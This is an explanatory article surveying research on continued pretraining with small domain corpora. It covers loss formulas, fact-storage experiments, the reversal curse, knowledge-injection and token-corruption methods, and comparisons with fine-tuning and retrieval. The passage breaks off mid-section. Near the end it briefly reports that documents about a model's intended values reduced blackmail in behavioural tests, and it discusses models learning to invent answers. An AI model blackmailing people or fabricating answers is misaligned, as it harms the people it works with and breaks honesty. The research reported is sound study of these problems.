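# Continued pretraining on small domain corpora: what it achieves and where the gains stop

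## What continued pretraining is and when a corpus is small

Continued pretraining is the further training of an already pretrained language model on running text, usually from one domain such as law, medicine or a company's internal documents. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, as it was in the first round of training. Organisations use the method to give a general model knowledge or skill that its original training data covered thinly. It has worked well in domains with billions of words of text, but much less well in the many domains that have far less, perhaps a few hundred documents. AI developers have lately run into the same problem, because they now write small sets of documents about how an AI model should behave and train on them in this way.

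### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building that vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". Merging the most frequent pair, "ab", into "d" gives "dcddc", and then merging "dc" into "e" gives "ede". On text from the internet, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Common words are mostly single tokens, and rarer ones take several.

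Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training text supplies the token that did come next, and the loss is high when the model gave that token little probability. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, and a model with parameters θ, the average loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

With natural logarithms, a token with predicted probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers L.

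The formula weights every token equally, "regardless of quality or downstream relevance", as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says of pretraining. Each token in a clinical guideline's page header therefore counts as much as each token in the line that gives the dose. Developers sometimes correct for this by hand. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA training recipe that leaves hashes, timestamps and repeated delimiters out of the loss.

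### The order of the training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest example of the later stages because its developers published the data and checkpoints for all of them. The token counts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

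| Stage | Training data | What training optimises | Tokens in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad web text, academic papers, code | Next-token loss | Up to 5.9 trillion |
| Midtraining | Selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, some instructions | Next-token loss | 100 billion |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | Next-token loss | 50 or 100 billion, by model size |
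| Supervised fine-tuning | Example prompts and responses | Next-token loss, usually on the response only | |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | A higher probability for the better response relative to the worse | |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, many with checkable answers | A reward for good responses | |

The first three stages produce the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably behave like an assistant. The last three stages make up post-training and are small by comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports a total of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training. The objective also changes when post-training begins. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that retrained the earlier OLMo 2 1B from the end of its first stage, reports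 ordinary next-token loss throughout midtraining and three different objectives after it.

Continued pretraining belongs on the base-model side of that boundary, next to midtraining, and authors disagree about how to tell the two apart. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word "midtraining", on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two terms as names for one stage, meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning rather than teach it new knowledge. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a series of annealing-style phases, in which the learning rate falls while the data improves.

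Two other papers distinguish midtraining from continued pretraining by the data mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines midtraining as a phase that keeps some general text in the mix, and treats continued pretraining as the limiting case with no general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that midtraining inherits the learning-rate schedule of pretraining, whereas continued pretraining does not take that schedule into account.

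Researchers do not apply these distinctions consistently. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) presents Llemma, a mathematics model, as an exemplary case in its discussion of midtraining, while Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, list it under continued pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "continued pretraining" stage that ends with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and Singhal and colleagues classify that stage as midtraining. Yang and colleagues also use replay, which mixes general text into the domain training, so their runs would not count as pure continued pretraining under Liu and colleagues' definition.

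Most of the confusion between continued pretraining and midtraining goes away if the first term names an operation and the second a stage in the training schedule. Continued pretraining is further next-token training on running text, with or without replay. Midtraining is a late stage of building a base model, before post-training, that uses selected data. Most midtraining is therefore also continued pretraining. A company that adapts another developer's released model, as Cursor did with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, is also doing continued pretraining, but outside the original developer's schedule.

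### Domain-adaptive pretraining in 2020

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether a broadly trained model still benefits from a second round of pretraining on one domain, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining. Earlier projects such as BioBERT had tried single domains, but they compared four. They started with RoBERTa, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, and trained a separate copy for one pass over each corpus: biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.10 billion), news (6.66 billion) and Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples for eight classification tasks.

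The benefit was greatest where the domain differed most from RoBERTa's original data. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on classifying the purpose of citations in research papers, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news stories by topic. A control experiment tested whether any extra text would have helped. Models adapted to a domain unrelated to the task generally scored below RoBERTa with no adaptation, though they scored slightly higher on the two computer science tasks.

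The study also tested task-adaptive pretraining, which uses only the unlabelled text of a task's own training set, for 100 epochs (full passes over the data). With the 1,688 citation examples this raised the score from 63.0 to 67.4, and on five of the eight tasks it beat adaptation to the whole domain. With 500 examples from medical abstracts the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. These results look encouraging for small corpora, but they come from classification tasks with labelled fine-tuning afterwards, where familiarity with a genre's vocabulary and style helps a lot. The study did not test whether RoBERTa could state what the documents said.

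### How small is small

Yang and colleagues collected the sizes of continued-pretraining projects on modern language models and set their own corpus beside them.

| Project | Domain | Model parameters | Unique domain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Medicine | 13B | 14.9 billion |
| Minerva | Science and engineering | 8B, 62B, 540B | 26–38.5 billion |
| SaulLM-7B | Law | 7B | 30 billion |
| MediTron | Medicine | 7B, 70B | 46.7 billion |
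| Llemma | Mathematics | 7B, 34B | 50–55 billion |
| DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | 7B | 500 billion |
| SaulLM-54B and 141B | Law | 54B, 141B | 520 billion |
| Code Llama | Code | 7B, 13B, 34B | 520–620 billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Articles and short books | 8B | 1.3 million |

The corpus in the last row has 265 texts of about 5,000 tokens each. It is more than 10,000 times smaller than the smallest corpus above it, and more than 1,000 times smaller than the Amazon reviews of 2020. Yet many organisations would be glad to have that much clean text on their own subject.

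Small corpora are hard to learn from because they lack variety as well as tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, a model needs to see a fact in hundreds to thousands of diverse forms to learn it, and a small corpus may state it only once. They give the example of a new area of mathematics covered only in a few textbooks. Linear algebra, by contrast, is easier for a model to learn because lecture notes, forum discussions and program code all present it differently. They also note that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, which suggests that the training method is at least as much of a problem as the documents. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) still calls learning from small specialised corpora "highly data-inefficient".

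A corpus is small, in the sense that causes trouble, when most of its content appears in only one wording, so no fixed number of tokens separates small from large. A parts catalogue of 50 million tokens could well be small by that test, while a much shorter set of documents that supports the same ten principles with many different arguments might not be.

### Four results that all go by the name of gain

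A claim that continued pretraining "worked" can refer to any of four results, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest gain to measure is a lower loss on held-out text from the domain. Gururangan and colleagues saw masked-token loss fall from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers and from 1.63 to 1.34 on computer science papers. On news it rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, but performance didn't drop on either of the two news tasks. Loss can also fall a good deal while the model retains few of the domain's facts, because every token has equal weight and the model can improve by learning a genre's layout and stock phrases.

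The evidence is mixed on whether loss predicts results further downstream. Cursor ran its recipe on a smaller model at three levels of compute, gave each version a little supervised fine-tuning and then identical reinforcement learning, and found that lower loss after the fine-tuning went with higher reward. Singhal and colleagues found that bits-per-byte (a form of the same loss) and other base-model measures improved with midtraining but did not track the results after post-training closely enough to guide their decisions. The two findings may be compatible, because Cursor compared different amounts of compute for one recipe, while Singhal and colleagues wanted a measure for choosing between recipes, which is harder to do using loss.

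Most owners of a small corpus want the model to recall facts from it, so that the model can answer questions about the documents without having them in its context.

A third result is better task performance, which need not involve recall of any particular document. Singhal and colleagues tested two NVIDIA models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The smaller model scored 55.8% without midtraining and 62.8% after midtraining on 500 billion tokens of software-engineering data, with the same supervised fine-tuning in both cases. These scores don't measure whether the model could recite the repositories it was trained on.

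Finally, training can change how a model behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) midtrained models on documents that covered a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on only five of the rules. Midtraining on the charter raised adherence to the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. The paper calls this generalisation weak. Testing whether the models could recite the two rules would not have measured adherence, since a model may recite a rule correctly and still not follow it.

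### Measuring recall: the share of the gap closed

Closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without the source document, is a fairly clean measure of recall. Open-book accuracy is the share it answers correctly with the document, or the relevant passages from it, in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used 4,609 multiple-choice questions about their 265 texts. They added the text's title and author to each question, because a question such as "Where was he born?" can't be answered without knowing which text it is about.

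They also checked that there was something left to learn from the texts. GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one they trained, scored 51.30% closed-book and 86.09% open-book. If the two scores had been close, the texts would already have been familiar to GPT-4 and a poor choice for the experiment. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%, and a closed-book score of 40% reflects less knowledge than it seems to.

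The two accuracies combine into one ratio, the share of the gap closed:

(A_trained − A_base) / (A_open − A_base)

Here A_base and A_trained are the model's closed-book accuracy before and after training, and A_open is the untrained model's accuracy with the source document in the prompt. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly before training and 52% after, and the untrained model answers 70% correctly with the document, then training has closed (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30, or 40%, of the gap.

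A high ratio may reflect either good learning or a low ceiling, and readers need all three underlying accuracies to tell which. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the untrained model answers only 55% of questions correctly when given the document. The same 12-point improvement now closes 12/15, or 80%, of the gap, although the model has learned nothing more. The figure of about 80% that Yang and colleagues report for a synthetic corpus is a ratio of this kind. Its ceiling is the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model given retrieved passages, which is far below GPT-4's 86%.

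## What a model learns from a small corpus used as it stands

The simplest way to use a small corpus is to train on it unchanged for a few epochs. The loss on that text usually falls quickly, but closed-book accuracy tends to rise by a few points at best. Yang and colleagues saw no gain from the raw text of their 265 articles and books. A fast drop in loss with little or no gain in accuracy makes sense under a next-token loss when each fact appears once, in one wording.

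### One sentence and three questions

Suppose a water company's maintenance manual contains the following sentence (an invented one), and the facts in it appear nowhere else:

"The Tarn Valley station runs on two Corvid 400 pumps, whose seals need replacing every 900 hours."

Before training, the model might give the token "900" a probability of 0.002 after the words that precede it, which adds 6.2 to the summed loss. After ten epochs the probability might be 0.95, and the token then adds only 0.05. By the measure that training optimises, the model has learned this part of the sentence almost perfectly. But all that had to change was the probability of "900" after one exact run of words. An engineer is more likely to ask something like this:

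1. How often do the seals on a Corvid 400 need replacing? The question never mentions the station, and the words leading up to the answer are different.
2. Which station uses Corvid 400 pumps? In the manual the station comes before the pump, so the model never had to predict the station from the pump.
3. The Tarn Valley pumps have run for 2,000 hours since installation. How many seal changes should the log show? The model has to recall the interval and then work out that the answer is two.

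A model could answer all three questions if training had linked the interval to the pump, and the pump to the station, independently of the sentence's wording. Memorising the wording lowers the loss just as far as forming these links. Training could still form them, so we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

The cleanest experiment is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which used biographies of 100,000 people, invented so that no model could have encountered them before. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

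A model trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the second half of the people correctly. It did best on birth date, which always came right after the person's name in the biography, but still got only 33% of those questions right. Even after 1,350 passes over the biographies, a larger model also failed under every fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

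Variety in the training text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Accuracy on the second half of the people |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random sentence order | 96.6% |

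Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, which suggests that a lack of synonyms was not the main problem. Adding a French translation alongside the English raised accuracy to about 40%.

To see why order matters, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could only guess the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, who went to this university, works at this company". A question that gives only the name leaves out the other details the model needs to recall the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly all the attributes before the biography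 had stated any of them. In the pump example, a model that failed in the same way would tie "900 hours" to the whole sentence about Tarn Valley. It would get the first question wrong, and the third as well, since the arithmetic needs the same fact.

The 9.7% figure comes from models trained only on biographies, so it may not hold for continued pretraining, which starts with a model already trained on a wide variety of text. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggests that this earlier training helps. When they included several biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for those who had just one. Training on some facts in many forms seems to teach a model a better way to store other facts.

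Pretrained models also have this problem. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual recipe of continued pretraining on new documents followed by fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, and found that the resulting models struggled to answer questions. In a later version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li cite this work as confirmation that their results hold for a pretrained Llama-7B model.

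Allen-Zhu and Li also got good retrieval from a single biography per person by mixing the questions about the first half of the people into training from the start. Accuracy on the second half then reached 86.6%. This took about four question entries for every biography entry. The model first picked up facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which they compare to studying to pass a test.

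### The reversal curse

The question about which station uses the pumps is also difficult because a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made this failure widely known.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment on whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. The researchers used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random so that the original training data could not reveal the answers. For one group of celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group the description came first. After fine-tuning, a prompt in the opposite order made the correct completion no more likely than a random one. Facts in unhelpful positions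 were hard to retrieve in the biography experiment, but here the researchers could measure no knowledge of the facts in the reverse direction.

Later work has changed the explanation for the reversal curse more than the finding itself. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts text from left to right, with GLM, a model family trained to fill in blanks. GLM scored about 80% on a reversed task, and Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. So the training objective is at least part of the cause, and the curse is not a fixed limit of language models.

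In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on every passage both forwards and backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same compute, their models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way. The paper also argues that more data won't remove the reversal curse, because most facts are rare even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. This argument applies even more strongly to a manual that states each fact once.

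A model needs more than to see text in both directions. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested BERT-type models, which, like RoBERTa, use the words on both sides of a gap. After fine-tuning, these models couldn't answer the biography questions, however varied the biographies were, unless the answer was a single word or a few independent ones, such as a day, month and year. Adding a sentence that puts the pump first and the station second is easier for the owner of a small corpus than using a new objective.

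### What 117 news articles added

*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on real documents, which are much less tidy than invented biographies. It used 117 world-news articles from 2023 and 2024. The model, Llama-2-7B-chat, couldn't have learned about the events beforehand because its training data ends in September 2022. GPT-4o wrote four questions for each article, 468 in all. Llama-2-7B-chat answered them in its own words, and another language model marked the answers against reference answers.

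Training lasted two epochs, which on the raw articles alone meant only about 30 updates of the model's parameters. The other training runs added 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 machine-written versions of each article to the originals. Abonizio and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a search tool finds relevant text and puts it in the prompt, and they measured a ceiling by supplying the right article with each question. To check for forgetting, they averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of common sense, reading and school science.

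| What the model had | Accuracy on the news questions | Average on the seven control tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training and no article | Lowest | Starting level |
| Training on the raw articles | Modestly higher | Above the starting level |
| Raw articles plus generated instructions and answers | About the same as raw articles | Largest fall of any method |
| Raw articles plus paraphrases from one prompt | Rose with the number of versions, and approached retrieval of passages | Little change as versions increased |
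| Raw articles plus rewordings in three styles | Much the same as paraphrases | Rose at first, then fell as versions increased |
| Raw articles plus the three styles and question-answer pairs | Rose to about the level of retrieving a whole article | Rose at first, then fell as versions increased |
| Retrieval of five passages | Well below retrieval of a whole article | Large fall |
| Retrieval of one whole article | Almost at the ceiling | Large fall |
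| The right article in the prompt | Ceiling, a few points above the best training run | |

This order matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that raw text adds a little and varied versions of the same text add much more. Abonizio and colleagues note that one or two versions should be enough for a model to learn a small piece of information, but theirs kept improving up to 20 versions and beyond.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the raw text, however. In the largest runs the model trained twice on 41 texts for each article, while in the raw run it trained twice on the article alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more training rather than more variety. Abonizio and colleagues chose two epochs because that worked best in preliminary runs, and the 1,350 passes over single biographies suggest that repetition alone would not have produced the same improvement. A run on the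 raw articles with the same number of updates would have shown whether this was true.

The best result, close to the ceiling, should also be read with some caution, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the question-answer pairs in the training data. The researchers checked for overlap, but two sets of questions written by one model about the same article will probably resemble each other. Leaving out the question-answer pairs caused a large drop when GPT-4o wrote the training text and a smaller one when Llama-2-7B wrote its own. The results without those pairs are the safer guide, and they only approached those of passage retrieval. Which of the two models wrote the plain paraphrases made no significant difference, so the gain doesn't depend on knowledge added by a stronger model.

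*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) reports less favourable results for two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Every form of continued pretraining it tested, including training on rephrased text, stayed about 30% below a model that had the right document in its prompt. The models were better at recalling the broad outline of an event, such as its causes and effects, than details such as where it happened and who was involved. This is a drawback for many small corpora, such as manuals, that consist mostly of details.

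In the news experiment, a little training on news unexpectedly raised the average score on the control tests, though it probably didn't improve the model's common sense. Abonizio and colleagues suspect their scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the multiple-choice answers and may favour base models over chat models. A short return to next-token training could therefore raise a chat model's score without making it more capable. The average later fell as the number of versions grew, which looks more like real forgetting, for which replay is the usual remedy.

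Retrieval did badly on the control tests because the researchers put retrieved news in front of every question, including questions about elementary science. Irrelevant text can mislead a model, but a working system could avoid most of this by not searching the news archive for such questions. The set-up may also explain the poor result for generated instructions. A separate model wrote them, and in earlier work the method did best with several examples in that model's prompt. Here the news articles were so long that only one example fit.

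### Corrupting the input instead of rewriting the text

In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) report results for plain next-token training on even smaller corpora. Two are IBM technical books of 25,400 and 78,000 tokens. A third describes 24 fictitious companies in 84,800 tokens, and the last covers obscure subjects from Wikipedia, with questions from the PopQA dataset. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to 64 epochs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A language model graded the answers.

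| Training | Book 1 | Book 2 | Companies | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Next-token training on the raw text | 29.7% | 14.6% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| The same, with random tokens in the input | 43.5% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| The same, with mask tokens in the input | 38.3% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 25.9% |

Plain training added 3.8 points on average. The company documents are the most informative case, because the model could not have learned their contents beforehand. Accuracy there doubled, but the trained model still got more than 86% of the questions wrong. Pulivarthi and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on a separate set of questions, so stopping at a bad moment doesn't explain this result. Under plain training, the loss on those separate questions reached its lowest point within seven epochs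 and then rose sharply, which means that more passes over the same text made the correct answers less likely.

The model's wrong answers had the right form and sounded plausible. Asked who founded a fictitious publishing company, it named Emily Carter, a former graphic designer, instead of Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. It gave another company's annual revenue as $15 million instead of $12 million. One would expect such errors if the model had learned how company profiles usually read but remembered the details only imprecisely. Their plausibility also makes them hard for a user to spot.

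KItCAT is an attempt to vary the training text without using a language model to rewrite it. In each epoch it replaces a random selection of the input tokens and leaves the prediction targets unchanged. The start of the pump sentence might become "The Tarn Valley otter runs on two Corvid 400 pumps, whose seals Tuesday replacing every", and the model must still predict "900". Because the selection changes each epoch, the model never sees quite the same input twice, and a memorised run of words is a less reliable guide to the next token.

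Write x̃ for the corrupted text. The loss becomes

L_c(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log P_θ(x_t | x̃_1, …, x̃_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

averaged over many random corruptions. This equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

(1/T) × Σ [log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − log P_θ(x_t | x̃_1, …, x̃_{t−1})]

The penalty is large when damage to the earlier words sharply lowers the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives "900" a probability of 0.95 after the intact sentence but 0.01 after a damaged one. That token adds 4.6 to the sum in the penalty. If the probability after the damaged sentence is 0.80, it adds only 0.17. Training therefore favours a model that can predict "900" from whichever relevant words survive, such as the pump's name and the mention of seals. That should help with the engineer's first question. It is harder to see how it could help with the second, because the corrupted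 text still mentions the station before the pump.

Random replacement raised the average to 27.7%, about ten points above plain training. Pulivarthi and colleagues also tried two more elaborate schemes. Swapping in plausible words suggested by a second model averaged 23.0%, and hiding mainly the informative keywords averaged 19.6%. Plausible substitutes may do less well because they can turn a true sentence into a false but sensible one, whereas a random word like "otter" is obviously noise. The best results came from corrupting 15% to 30% of the tokens. At 50%, random replacement on the company documents scored 17.4%, not far above plain training.

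The improvement was much smaller in the other two model families, though the paper describes it as consistent across all three. With Qwen3-14B, plain training averaged 17.8% and the better of the two simple schemes 19.9%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, they averaged 13.9% and 14.8%. On some of the individual corpora, random replacement did worse than plain training. Corruption seems worth trying, since it takes only about one and a half times as much compute as plain training, but a gain of ten points on one model and one or two on the others isn't evidence that it solves the problem.

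Rewriting still helps when corruption is used. On the company documents with Mistral, masking the original text did about as well as plain training on text that a much larger model had rephrased ten times, at roughly 15% of the total compute. But the highest score on those documents, 53.1%, came from applying corruption to a synthetic corpus about ten times the size of the original.

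## Choosing between continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and retrieval

The owner of the pump manual could continue pretraining on its text, turn it into questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning, or leave the model unchanged and have a search tool put the right page in the prompt. For teaching new facts, the evidence tends to favour training on documents over training on question-answer pairs, and retrieval usually does better than continued pretraining on the raw text. But most of the comparisons change several things at once, so the size of the differences is still uncertain.

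### Which tokens carry the loss

Supervised fine-tuning usually counts the next-token loss on the response only, which practitioners call masking the prompt. Give each token a mask value m_t, which is 1 in the response and 0 in the prompt. The masked loss is then

L_mask(θ) = −[Σ m_t × log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})] / Σ m_t, with both sums over t = 1, …, T

If every m_t is 1, this is the ordinary loss of continued pretraining. If the question tokens are masked (m_t = 0), the model can still use them to predict the response, but the loss doesn't train it to predict them.

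Here is the fact about the pump seals in both formats, with the tokens that carry loss in bold.

| Format | Training text |
|---|---|
| Document | **The Tarn Valley station runs on two Corvid 400 pumps, whose seals need replacing every 900 hours.** |
| Question and answer | How often do the seals on a Corvid 400 need replacing? **Every 900 hours.** |

In the document, "900" is one of 17 words that count toward the loss, compared with one of three in the question-answer pair, so the pair puts far more of the training signal on the number an engineer would ask about. The pair also links the interval to the pump without mentioning the station. But it doesn't train the model to recall which station has the pumps, or how many, so someone has to write more questions to cover those facts.

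*Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Question-answer training gives a sparse signal because only the facts the question writer selected contribute to the loss. Training on documents covers all the facts in them but doesn't directly teach a model to answer questions.

| | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Running text from the domain | Prompts with responses, usually in a chat format |
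| Tokens that carry loss | All of them | Usually the response only |
| What it mostly teaches | The content and language of the domain | How to respond, and when to use what the model knows |
| What it needs | Each fact in many wordings, and usually some fine-tuning afterwards | Good responses to realistic prompts, preferably about things the model already knows |

The format of the text and the choice of tokens to train on are separate decisions, and researchers combine them freely. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares four formats made from the same documents, including the two above. The third is a continuation format, which supplies one passage as context and counts loss only on the next passage. The fourth puts the source passage in the prompt with the question and counts loss on the answer. It probably trains a model to find answers in a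 text more than to remember them.

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are even harder to distinguish when the pretraining text includes question-answer pairs. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts pretraining documents into instructions with answers, about three per document, and pretrains on roughly 23 billion tokens of this data from one dataset and 300 billion from another. *IKnow* (2025) tests instruction-style tasks inside continued pretraining. Kou and colleagues do the reverse and put whole documents in the response, which trains the model to reproduce a document from a summary, an outline or a short instruction to read it. The data format and the loss mask matter more for judging an experiment than whether the training stage is called pretraining or fine-tuning.

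Kou and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on question-answer pairs and merged the result with the original model to restore general abilities. In their clearest case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 50.5% of questions about one document collection correctly, compared with 42.4% after question-answer training alone. Longer training accounts for part of that lead, possibly more than half. When they trained on question-answer pairs alone for the same number of tokens, which took between 11 and 21 epochs, accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points in both models they tested on that collection. On a second collection, the extra epochs made almost no difference to one model and lowered the other's accuracy. Training on documents therefore probably adds something that repeating the questions can't.

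### When the model lacks the background knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning can fail to teach a model some of its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models until the training loss settled, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked it repeatedly. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than 20% of attempts. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

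One possible cause was that the base model lacked knowledge the examples depended on. To test this, Xue and colleagues picked out facts that the base model almost never produced, even when asked repeatedly. They collected about 20 documents on each unknown entity from Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model, and mixed one part of this text with four parts of general text. They continued pretraining on the mixture, then repeated the original fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned without the new documents for ten epochs instead of two. The table gives the changes in accuracy relative to the two-epoch run.

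| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Ten epochs instead of two | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 12,873 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 8,452 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| TechFAQ (information technology) | 5,621 | +1.4 | +8.7 |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 10,150 | +1.1 | +8.0 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives larger gains from continued pretraining, between 9.4% and 14.1%, including 12.5% on MedQA, but doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or relative gains. Elsewhere, the paper uses the percent sign for both. It reports a rise from 82.3% to 85.1% as +2.8%, a difference in points, and a rise from 0.41 to 0.53 as +29%, a relative gain. The two sets of figures might describe the same result, since a rise of 8.3 points from a score of about 66% is a relative gain of 12.5%, but this can't be confirmed from the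 appendix, which sets every starting score to zero. The appendix's smaller figures are safer to quote.

The size of the added corpus is also unclear, because the paper reports only that it had about 20 documents per unknown entity.

A bigger problem is that the continued-pretraining runs received information that the longer fine-tuning runs never saw. Unsurprisingly, extra epochs couldn't supply knowledge missing from the data. The experiment doesn't show that documents are a better format, because Xue and colleagues didn't rewrite the new documents as question-answer pairs and fine-tune on those. Although the main text describes similar benefits for OLMo2-7B, the appendix reports that continued pretraining lowered that model's results on all six of the broader benchmarks, by between 1.2% and 8.1%.

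### The same content as documents and as chats

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on documents with training on chats, keeping the content nearly constant. They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how its model should behave, then converted each set of documents into chats. For every document, Claude wrote a user question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. Because the answer contained nearly the whole document, computing the loss only on the answer would still have covered almost all of the content.

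Kutasov and colleagues tried several styles of document, some describing what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others describing how Claude tends to behave. All of them did better than the chats on tests of factual recall and hallucination. On open-ended questions about the model's values, documents did only slightly better than chats. Kutasov and colleagues consider these questions closer to a test of behaviour, for which chat data is generally useful.

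They argue that a model learns a lot of true information from documents during pretraining, and that later chat training mostly teaches it how to use that information. When a chat presents a fact the model has never encountered, training could teach it the fact, but could also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject. The second lesson would also lower the loss, since an assistant that makes things up would plausibly give an answer that nothing else the model has learned supports.

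This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they "don't fully understand" why the documents worked better. Their post covers only Anthropic's own models and shows the results in charts, without giving the numbers in the text. Documents of this kind also reduced blackmail in behavioural tests, a separate result that depends on more than recall.

### New facts and hallucination

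The idea that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to invent answers predates Anthropic's experiment. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the first well-controlled test of it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is. Before fine-tuning, they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the proportion of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set of fixed size and tested the model on other questions.

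The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. By 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

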